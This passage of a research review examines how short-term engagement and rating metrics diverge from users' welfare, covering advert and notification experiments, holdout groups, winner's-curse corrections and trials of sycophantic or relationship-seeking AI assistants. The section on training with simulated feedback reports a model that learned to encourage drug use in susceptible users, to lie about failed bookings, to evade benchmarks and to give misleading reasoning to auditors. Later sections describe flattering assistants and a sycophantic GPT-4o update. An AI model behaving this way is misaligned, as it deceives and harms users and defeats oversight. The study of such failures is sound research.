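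Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the campaign revealed an unmet taste for celebrity videos. The recommender learned from the extra views and kept supplying similar clips. A test that ended with the campaign would have missed this second effect. More viewing at 3 a.m. doesn't prove that people were worse off, but the campaign was meant to reduce it.

### Adverts and notifications over many months

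Google's researchers had a commercial reason to study slow changes in behaviour. If people who see many poor adverts learn to stop looking at them, a short test will overstate what extra adverts earn. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) call this learned neglect "ads blindness". They call the reverse, in which good adverts teach people to look more often, "ads sightedness".

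Researchers needed to separate what users had learned from the immediate effect of seeing different adverts. In one method, two randomly chosen groups see different adverts for a long period and then the same adverts. If the groups click at different rates once the adverts are identical, the difference must come from their earlier experience. However, the result comes late, and by then users may have begun to unlearn the habit.

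A second method measures learning while the experiment is running. One group sees the new adverts every day, and each day the researchers also show them to a fresh group that has not been seeing them. Both groups see the same adverts that day, so a gap between their click rates again reflects what the long-exposed group has learned. Google identified people by browser cookies, and users deleting their cookies makes the comparison less accurate.

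In a hypothetical example, a search page carries two adverts and users click each one in 3% of searches, giving 60 clicks per 1,000 searches. In a short test, adding a third advert raises the total to 90. Over the following months, users learn to skip adverts and the rate falls to 1.9%, which leaves 57 clicks per 1,000 searches, fewer than with two adverts. If the operator then showed everybody two adverts, the group that had been shown three would produce only 38 clicks per 1,000 searches at that lower rate.

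Hohnhold and colleagues found that users' blindness to adverts depended on the quality of the adverts they had seen and of the pages those adverts led to. They built a model that predicts the long-run effect from short-run measurements, so that teams would not have to wait months for each decision. Google used the findings to give quality more weight in its advert auction and to cut the number of adverts on mobile search. Considering long-run revenue led the company to make changes that users probably wanted too, but the outcome measured was still clicks. A person who has learned to skip adverts without effort may barely mind them, and the company loses more from the skipping than the person does.

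*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2018) reports an experiment on Pandora, an internet radio service where listeners can't easily skip adverts. Pandora assigned listeners to different amounts of advertising and kept them in those groups for well over a year. People who heard more adverts listened less, and the gap kept widening, so a one-month test would have found only a fraction of the eventual effect. For a given total number of adverts, it made little difference how they were divided into breaks. Some listeners responded by paying for the version without adverts.

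The gap may be widening because users' annoyance builds up with each increase in adverts, instead of fading as they adapt. It could also widen if listeners were equally annoyed throughout and differed only in how long they took to find another service. In either case, the operator loses more than its early data suggest. Listeners who paid to escape the adverts complicate any welfare estimate, because they lost money but kept a service they evidently valued.

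*Notifications: why less is more* (2022), by Facebook analysts, describes an experiment that sent some users only the notifications they were most likely to value. Visits to the app fell at first, as one would expect with fewer prompts to return, but recovered over the following months. In the long run, both use and satisfaction were higher than among users who received the usual number of notifications. One plausible reason is that people pay more attention to notifications once most of them are worth opening.

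A team that decided whether to launch changes based on two weeks of visits would have rejected this one, and might have approved twenty small increases in notifications for the same reason. But the report is a company's account of its own success, and companies have little reason to publish trials in which sending fewer notifications only reduced use. All three cases also involve interruptions, so they are weaker evidence about changes to ranking, which people may not notice.

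### Nine years without adverts

Adverts on Facebook are a good test of whether persistent annoyances steadily reduce what a service is worth to people. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) used an experiment in which Facebook had shown no adverts to a small random group of users for up to nine years. The researchers offered people from this group and ordinary users real money to give up Facebook for a while. The value that the two groups placed on the service did not differ significantly.

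The sample was large enough that a big difference would probably have shown up. Adverts in a feed may therefore do users little harm, or finding things they want to buy may offset the annoyance. This makes it harder to infer from the Pandora trial that small irritations must add up to a large loss. However, a reader can scroll past an advert in a feed, while a Pandora listener has to sit through it. The studies also measured different outcomes. Pandora's researchers measured how much people listened, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how much people would have to be paid to leave.

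That price may not change much with adverts. The student experiments on TikTok and Instagram found that much of what keeps people on a platform is the presence of others. If most of Facebook's value to a user comes from her family's messages, she might demand almost the same payment to leave with or without adverts, even if she would much prefer not to see them. Asking her directly what she would pay to remove the adverts could give a different answer.

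Here too, some people who could not stand the adverts may have left during the nine years, and a survey of current users would not include them. The remaining users who see adverts would then be unusually tolerant of them, so the survey would understate the adverts' effect. The ad-free group also received Facebook's other updates, so the experiment measures the effect of one lasting feature rather than the combined effect of nine years of changes.

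### Adding up the winners

Many companies estimate a year's progress by adding the measured gains of everything they released. The total is usually too high because of what statisticians call the winner's curse. An update with a modest true effect is more likely to pass its test when chance has inflated the estimate, so released updates disproportionately have inflated estimates.

Lee and Shen (2018), who worked on the problem for Airbnb, proposed a correction for the total in *Winner's Curse*. Suppose test i gives an estimated gain Xᵢ with standard error σᵢ, and the company releases the update if Xᵢ is above a threshold kᵢ. The amount to subtract from the summed gains is

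Σ σᵢ φ((kᵢ − Xᵢ) / σᵢ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and the sum covers every test, including those that failed. If Xᵢ were replaced by the update's true effect, each term would be the probability of release multiplied by the average overstatement when release happens. The true effect is unknown, so the estimate stands in for it.

A hypothetical operator runs five tests of changes to a feed, each with a standard error of 0.10 percentage points. It releases any change with an estimated gain in time spent above 0.20%.

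| Test | Estimated gain | Released? | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% | yes | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.22% | yes | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.15% | no | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.04% | no | 0.011 |
| 5 | −0.10% | no | 0.000 |

The two released updates appear to add 0.52%. Subtracting corrections of about 0.11 percentage points leaves 0.41%. Test 3 contributes to the correction even though the operator rejected it, because with slightly better luck it would have passed and inflated the total. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing* that the method therefore applies to a group of estimates and can't correct any single one. The method is also approximate. If none of the updates had any real effect and the threshold were two standard errors, as it is here, the correction would on average subtract almost twice as much as it should.

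Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, uses a different method that also works for individual releases. He treats true effects as draws from a bell curve whose centre and spread come from past tests, and moves each estimate towards that centre. For example, if the centre is zero and true effects vary about as much as the measurement error, an estimated gain of 0.30% becomes 0.15%. For Amazon's tests from 2023, this method gave a total gain in an engagement metric nearly 60% smaller than the sum of the unadjusted estimates. With the same degree of inflation, an operator that added up twenty estimated gains of 0.5% would report a total gain of 10% when the true gain was about 4%.

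The Amazon figure compares two estimates, and nobody knows the true total. Repeated tests provide better evidence that the curse is real. Deng and colleagues took 1,026 experiments by one product team and randomly split the users of each into two halves. Using only the first half's results, they picked the 168 experiments that looked promising or harmful, then checked those experiments in the second half. The effects were larger in the first half than in the second, especially in experiments with fewer users, though very large effects needed little adjustment.

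At Meta, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, used 167 experiments that the company had repeated on new samples. On average, their adjusted estimates missed the repeat results by 21% less than the raw estimates. Much of the remaining error may be noise in the repeats. The right adjustment depends on the decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of the winner's curse, including how far the chosen version's estimate exceeds its true effect and how far the highest estimate exceeds the true effect of the version that is actually best.

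These corrections make estimates of a metric such as time spent more accurate, but they don't make it a measure of well-being. Selecting updates by their test results also leads the operator to understate harm, just as it leads the operator to overstate gains. Suppose a team measures well-being in each test, with 20,000 people in each group, and blocks any update whose estimated effect is below −0.02 standard deviations. If each update truly lowers well-being by 0.01, about 84% will pass, with an average estimated loss of only 0.007. After twenty such updates are released, the estimated losses add up to 0.14 standard deviations, while the true loss is 0.20.

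### Keeping some users on the old version

An operator with a holdout group can compare users who are still on V₀ with everyone else, instead of adding up the results of separate tests. The difference reflects every release, including any that passed its test by luck, so picking winners no longer inflates the total. It also includes effects that appear only when features combine, which Kessler's method ignores because it assumes that the tests are independent.

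A year-long holdout compares users who received a year of updates with users who received none, so the baseline stays fixed and both groups have time to get used to their versions. The operator can also check whether the updates changed what people want, for example by asking both groups how they would like to spend their evenings. If the answers differ, the updates probably shaped them, but the operator can't tell from the difference alone which set of wants is better.

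The company running a holdout decides how long its baseline stays fixed. According to *Don't be a Holdout holdout*, a post by Statsig, which sells experimentation software, most product teams on Facebook's main app keep 1–5% of users off their new features for six months. They measure the combined effect, end the holdout and start another. This schedule matches the cycle of performance reviews, but it also resets the baseline twice a year.

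Suppose updates lower well-being by 0.01 standard deviations every half-year, and 5,000 users are held back from each half-year's updates and answer a well-being survey. Comparing them with a much larger group of ordinary users has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations, so each half-year's updates would probably be judged harmless. After three years the total loss would be 0.06, which the same survey would almost certainly detect if the first holdout group were still using the original version.

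### Why old versions make imperfect baselines

To maintain an old version, engineers have to keep outdated code running beside the new, and some users miss real improvements. There is also an ethical limit, since few people would defend withholding a fix for a feature that encourages self-harm just to preserve an experiment. To find out which changes harmed users, the operator still needs to run separate tests or restore some of the old features one at a time.

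A holdout can understate harm because users affect one another. If a new ranking rewards angry posts, authors will write more of them, and people on the old ranking will see those posts too. Suppose the year's updates lower everyone's well-being by 0.08 standard deviations through what authors write, and by a further 0.02 among people who get the new ranking. Comparing the two groups would show a loss of 0.02, a fifth of the 0.10 that people on the new ranking actually lost. Assigning whole communities or regions to one version reduces this spillover, but it leaves fewer independent groups to compare, so the estimate is less precise. Some spillover also remains, because few friendships or popular accounts stay inside one region.

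Old versions also become outdated. A ranking model trained in January has no data on December's songs, slang or news, and its users may be dissatisfied for that reason alone. To address this, experimenters can keep the old rules and weights but retrain the predictions on recent data. If those data come from users of the new version, however, the old ranking will start to learn from behaviour that the new one has encouraged. Such learning can be persistent, as the celebrity clips in the sleep campaign show.

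Even a well-run holdout can measure effects only on the outcomes a company records. If those are visits and revenue, keeping some users on the old version for ten years will produce an excellent estimate of the updates' effect on both, but it won't measure whether the updates left users better off.

### Requiring holdouts by law

Most holdout results never become public. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) wrote *Better Feeds* for an expert group, convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, that includes academics and people with industry experience. They propose requiring platforms to continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the combined results and submit them to an independent auditor. Users in the holdout group would keep the product roughly as it was on the first day.

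Under the proposal, platforms would report three kinds of outcome: how many users in each group are still active after one, six and twelve months; what users say about their experiences in surveys or interviews; and measures of broader benefits and harms, such as well-being or conflict. If the metrics typically move by a few points a year, the holdout should be large enough to detect a change of about one percentage point. It should resemble the whole user base in age, region and intensity of use, with extra people from groups at higher risk, including minors and the heaviest 1% or even 0.1% of users. An average over all users could easily hide harm to the heaviest users.

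Moehring and colleagues think publicity would provide much of the motivation for companies to run these experiments. A company would want to show that people who received a year of updates were happier than people who didn't, and it could do so without revealing what the updates were. But it would also have a reason to neglect the old version used by the holdout group, the people who didn't receive the updates. If that version deteriorated, the company could report a large improvement without having improved anything. The auditor would therefore examine the recommender systems that both groups use, as well as who is in each group.

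As the one exception to the freeze, the proposal lets everyone receive changes meant specifically to prevent direct and immediate harm, without raising engagement or revenue. This answers the ethical objection, but somebody has to judge the purpose of each change, and a company could be tempted to call an awkward update a safety measure.

The platform would also define its own measures of benefit and harm. Moehring and colleagues recommend measures that outside researchers have validated, but the platform would still have some room to choose questions on which the new version does well. One of the past disclosures they praise came from Twitter, which kept some users off its personalised feed for years. The paper they cite from that experiment is about the amplification of politics, so it could not show whether people with the personalised feed were better off.

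The proposal calls for a new group every year, so a decline too small to detect in twelve months could continue indefinitely. Twelve months is only the minimum, though, and the rules would allow a platform to keep part of each year's group on its original version for several more years. Those users would be few and their version increasingly dated, but each additional year would make a slow decline easier to detect.

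## Experiments with AI assistants that users rate

The experiments on feeds and adverts mostly compared welfare with use. Researchers studying assistants have also examined whether the answers users rate highly are good for those users. They have used simulations, single conversations and trials of up to four weeks.

### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get good ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the assistant held many short conversations, the users rated them, and training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The team repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

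At first, all the simulated users gave what the researchers call gameable feedback, meaning that a harmful reply could earn a good rating. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drugs or theft and rewarded replies that supported giving in to it. The assistant learned to encourage drug use. In another setting, a flight-booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all.

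Real users would rarely all be so easy to exploit, so the team repeated the therapy setting with only 2% of users gameable. Each simulated user had a short written background, which for the 2% implied that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The simulation made these users reward encouragement. The others seemed independent and gave more sensible ratings. After training, the model encouraged harmful habits among the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It learned to distinguish the groups even when the backgrounds did not mention gullibility.

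An average can easily hide this behaviour. If the model encouraged a harmful habit in 90% of its conversations with the 2%, and never with anyone else, 1.8% of a random sample of conversations would be harmful. A benchmark might elicit none, because its prompts may lack the cues that set off the behaviour, and more prompts of the same kind would not help. On published tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original. The scores often did not change even when every user was gameable, so the small share of gameable users does not fully explain why the tests missed the behaviour.

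Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples until they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, but the therapy model remained almost as harmful while doing better on the benchmarks. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying, but it then steered people away from booking, which is harder to catch. In the therapy setting, the model's written reasoning almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, so an auditor relying on it could be misled too.

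This early result comes from simulated users and models with at most 27 billion parameters. The researchers wrote the rule that made some of these users reward harm, so the simulation shows that training can find such a weakness but not how many people have it. Williams and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people rating their answers to factual and coding questions. Later experiments have tested whether real users approve of replies that don't benefit them.

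### High ratings for one-sided advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions. Across several sets of questions, the models did so 49% more often than human advisers. They also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. That figure alone does not prove flattery, because a model answering at random would side with about half the posters.

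They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit users that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified.

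The preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the effects of the agreeing replies on four seven-point scales:

| Measure | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How right they felt they had been | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |
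| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the agreeing AI more. They called it objective or fair about as often as they did the disagreeing one, so they do not seem to have noticed the flattery. In the remaining experiment, with 801 people, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. This made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

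Each participant had only one session, and the researchers measured intentions rather than what people later did. It is also unclear whether being less willing to apologise left people worse off, because nobody had judged who was at fault in the live conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The result is still a concern for anyone who trains on ratings, because participants rated the replies before they could find out how the advice worked out. Ratings given some weeks later might be different.

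The design also doesn't show which assistant changed people's minds. The one that agreed with them may have made them less willing to apologise, or the one that called their behaviour unjustified may have made them more willing. An experiment could separate these effects by including an assistant that neither agrees with people nor calls their behaviour unjustified.

### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

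Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral version of GPT-4o that presented several perspectives, and used a second model to remove any validating language from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, participants did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, after a single conversation with the sycophantic version than after one with the neutral version. This suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the disagreeing assistant, although the two teams asked different questions.

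In their main trial, which tracked repeated use, they randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The assistants kept no memory between conversations.

The sycophantic assistant scored highest on the kinds of questions a company would be likely to ask after a conversation. People found it more helpful than the other two, felt better after using it and were more inclined to act on its advice. They also felt more understood, the only one of these ratings to rise over the three weeks.

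Outside the conversations, it gave people no measurable benefit over the neutral assistant. They did not feel better understood by other people, and emotional well-being did not differ between the three assistants. They were less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, or 0.20 standard deviations lower. They spent as much time with others as the neutral group. They also came closer to preferring their assistant to friends and family for personal advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

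This is some of the most direct evidence that people can rate an assistant more highly and be slightly worse off, at least in one part of their lives. It needs some caution because social satisfaction was one of several exploratory measures. The researchers also chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. And because the study compared two assistants with each other, it doesn't show whether people would have been more satisfied without one.

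Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that satisfaction fell because the AI made people feel nearly as well understood as their friends did. People who reported a smaller gap between the two were less satisfied, but the study did not randomise the size of the gap. Someone already having a bad month with friends might report both a small gap and low satisfaction. The randomised comparison shows that the sycophantic assistant lowered satisfaction relative to the neutral one, but it does not show that a smaller gap was the reason.

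In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these, 54.6% picked the sycophantic style, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it often said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

These reasons differ from what people said they wanted from an AI before trying one. When 228 people rated the support they would want in a personal difficulty, they valued practical advice equally from an AI and from someone close to them, but they valued emotional support much less from an AI. In a further experiment, the sycophantic assistant gave more emotional support than the neutral one, but its practical advice was no better. Its advantage was therefore the kind of support that people had said they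 mostly wanted from friends. They may have found that they liked getting emotional support from an AI too, but their choice does not show that they received better help.

### Advice that people follow

Acting on advice usually takes more effort than pressing thumbs-up, so it should be a stronger test of whether people value the advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers followed up two weeks later, and the rate was 60% even for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations.

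*People readily follow personal advice from AI* reports that the well-being of people who received such advice did not improve in the long run, and that it showed no significant lasting difference from that of people who had a casual conversation instead. If developers judged an assistant by how often people took its advice, it would look very successful without any evidence that its users' lives had improved.

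The advice may still have been good. One conversation is unlikely to change how someone feels about life as a whole two weeks later, and a person who finally books a dental appointment has benefited even if their score on a well-being scale does not change. Some participants may also have followed advice to do things they already intended to do. The trial tracked people over time but gave them only one advice session, so it cannot show the effect of asking an assistant about every decision for a year.

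Independent evidence suggests that such advice can be of reasonable quality. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies, with 210 participants, in which experts compared the most popular Reddit replies with replies from language models. The experts ranked the models' replies higher overall, including on effectiveness and warmth. GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The experts judged the content of the advice and did not assess what happened to people who took it.

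### Approval, liking, wanting and benefit

A favourable response to an assistant can mean several things. People may approve of an answer, for example by rating it helpful. They may also enjoy the conversation, want to continue or repeat it, or benefit from it. Someone can approve of a tax answer without enjoying it, or want another late-night chat even though they no longer enjoy these chats much. Psychologists who study addiction separate liking from wanting because people can want something without liking it much, as when a gambler keeps playing with less and less pleasure.

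*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured all four. The researchers adjusted how strongly a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, sought a relationship with the user by altering its internal activity. It was cold and formal at the lowest of five settings, while at the highest it joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a setting and had them talk to the assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

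The table compares the relationship-seeking settings with the relationship-avoiding ones. Differences are in points on 0–100 scales unless marked SD, for standard deviations:

| | Measure | Difference | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Helpfulness | +0.2 (not significant) | Stable |
| Liking | How engaging the assistant was | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 to 4 |
| Wanting | Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking |
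| Wanting | Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured at the start and end |
| Benefit | Emotional health | 0.00 SD | Measured at the start and end |
| Benefit | Social health | +0.04 SD (not significant) | Measured at the start and end |

A developer who asked users only after their first conversation how engaging the assistant was would have overestimated the lasting advantage of the relationship-seeking versions nearly threefold. Part of the advantage disappeared because people came to like the colder assistants more, by about 0.19 points per session, and enjoyed the warmer ones less, by 0.17 points per session. That decline is only about 3 points out of 100 over 20 sessions, so people did not come to dislike the relationship-seeking assistants.

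They did not gain from them either. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so even an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook is unlikely in either direction. Straight after a conversation, people were in a slightly better mood (by 2.5 points) with the relationship-seeking versions than with the colder ones, but this benefit shrank over the month.

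Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at a moderately warm setting, 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. An operator who tuned warmth to maximize enjoyment would therefore probably also come close to maximizing attachment. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28.

### How strong the evidence of wanting is

The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the assistant. Some of it may be ordinary sadness at something ending. Kirk and colleagues also gave participants the option to say goodbye to their assistant, which took extra time, and 44% did. On average, people with relationship-seeking assistants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with relationship-avoiding ones. So this behavioural measure supports growing attachment less than the questionnaires do.

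Over the month, wanting went up while liking went down for 23% of participants, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. The evidence does not fully support that label, because it depends on the same question about sadness, and someone who was losing interest but felt sorry on the last day could fit the pattern. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with relationship-seeking assistants than with relationship-avoiding ones, and about 9 points more common when people also discussed personal matters rather than politics.

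The trial also randomized the topic of conversation, and here it did find a small loss in emotional health. At first, people who talked about emotional and personal matters found the assistant more likeable and engaging than did those who debated political questions. They also relied on it more, and the gap in reliance grew during the month. Yet by the end their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower than the political group's.

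This does not necessarily mean that talking about feelings harmed them. The team also studied 1,506 other people who had only one conversation, at the start of the month. People who discussed personal matters for four weeks ended up about as well as this group, while those who discussed politics did slightly better. Perhaps the political debates helped, and the personal conversations took up time that could have gone to something equally useful. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or four weeks of them, so this comparison is weaker than those within the trial.

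### Loneliness and heavy use

Li and colleagues cite studies of AI companions in which, over a week of use, people felt less lonely just after using them. This relief can be a real benefit to someone alone at midnight, even if it is gone by the next day. It could still be a poor guide to long-run effects, because relief every evening could either give a person the confidence to see friends or make it easier to avoid them.

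In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They found no significant effect of these assignments on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

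Clark (2025), in a post of the same title, summarises the study's better-known finding, that people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. Heavy use may have caused these problems, but lonely people may also have had more reason to talk to a chatbot. Random assignment to a voice or a topic does not settle this, because people decided for themselves how much to use the chatbot.

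*Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a news summary of this trial and a related study, reports that using ChatGPT was associated with reduced loneliness. Loneliness can fall in the group as a whole even if the heaviest users remain lonelier than the rest. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so loneliness might have fallen anyway, for instance because of the time of year.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or to a comparison group, and found no significant effect on their social health or relationships after 21 days. With groups of about 90, though, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.4 standard deviations, so this one could easily have missed a change the size of the fall in social satisfaction that Ibrahim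 and colleagues found. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their relationships, but this is a correlation too.

A newer Google DeepMind trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), examined whether an assistant influences users more when it has more information about them. In the trial, 992 people talked to an assistant about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. One version had no information about them, one received summaries of their earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a long questionnaire. Personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information, but repeated use had more effect on how close they felt to the assistant and how useful they thought it was. In a two-day pilot, the assistant had sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so the researchers instructed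 every version not to do this. An assistant without that instruction might have had stronger effects.

However, Akbulut and colleagues randomised only the kind of personalisation. Everyone had five sessions, and the topic changed each day, so the changes they attribute to repeated use might partly reflect the topics or answering the same questions every evening. Randomly giving some people one session and others five, with the topics in random order, would show how much of the change was due to repetition. A longer trial with this design could also randomly vary how much people use the assistant, to test whether heavy use makes them lonelier.

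## Deployed systems whose reported metrics and users' experience parted

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Unlike the sycophantic assistants that researchers had built for the trials, this update had passed a company's ordinary release tests.

### An update that test users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes those tests. Staff try many small training changes separately, then combine them into one candidate model. Automated evaluations score the candidate's maths, coding and conversation, and safety tests check mainly for harm by malicious users. Experienced employees also spend time talking to it. Finally, a small number of users get the candidate in an A/B test, which records thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between paired answers,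 and patterns of use.

The April candidate did well in the automated evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No release test measured it either, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and launched the update.

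The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that users complained about the model's tone. OpenAI said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

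In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It later added that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

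To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the original rewards score a flattering answer 2 points below a balanced one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.8. With any one change, the balanced answer still wins by 1.2 points. With all three, the flattering answer wins by 0.4. Testing each change separately might therefore reveal no problem. But OpenAI also tested the combined model, so this example explains how the model became sycophantic better than it explains why OpenAI released it. The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, but not whether the answers flattered them.

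The case is good evidence that a model can receive favourable ratings despite what the company itself considers a serious fault, but it is weaker evidence about users' welfare. OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test and no measure of how users fared, and the update was fully released for only a few days. The people who complained may have been a minority, and most users may have liked the model as much as the test group did. OpenAI based its objection to the update on its own judgment, including a published standard for its models that discourages sycophancy.

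OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. It had not announced this update because it expected it to be fairly subtle. A sycophancy test covers only the fault that has already occurred, so the promise to act on testers' impressions may matter more. However, OpenAI would still decide when a vague impression was strong enough to stop a release that users liked.

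### Claude conversations and their ratings

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has studied a similar problem in its users' conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for three kinds of exchange that might weaken people's judgment. In the first, Claude might distort a user's beliefs, for example by agreeing that colleagues are secretly persecuting them. In the second, users let Claude make value judgments for them, such as whether a partner is a bad person. In the third, they hand over actions that express their values, for example by having Claude write a message to that partner and sending it unchanged.

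The team analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of exchange. To protect privacy, the researchers studied summaries of groups of similar conversations. The grades mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person really values or did afterwards.

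More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A grader that always answered "mild" would meet it on any set in which fewer than 5% of conversations were severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

They also analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The table gives the severe rates from the December sample and compares thumbs-up rates in the rated sample with the average for all rated conversations:

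| What Claude might distort | Severe potential | Thumbs-up rate where potential was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up rate where there were signs that distortion had occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

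In its summary of the study, Anthropic says that users rate these exchanges favourably in the moment but tend to rate them poorly when they appear to have acted on the outputs. The study compared different conversations and did not ask the same people twice, so it does not show that anyone changed their mind. The method also partly explains the low ratings. The study treated regret, such as a user saying "it wasn't me", as one sign of a distorted action, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. For beliefs, the signs included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which naturally go with a good rating. To find out whether people's opinions change, researchers would have to ask the same users after the conversation and again a few weeks later.

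This problem affects the high ratings for potentially harmful exchanges less. Those ratings come from ordinary use and are consistent with the trials in which people preferred sycophantic replies. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics, so it doesn't seem to arise just because people rate personal conversations more generously than coding help. But users chose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

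Training on human preferences may not reproduce this pattern exactly. The team generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful answers, then selected among them using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch did not make harmful answers much more or less common, so the reward model neither strongly favoured nor reliably penalised them.

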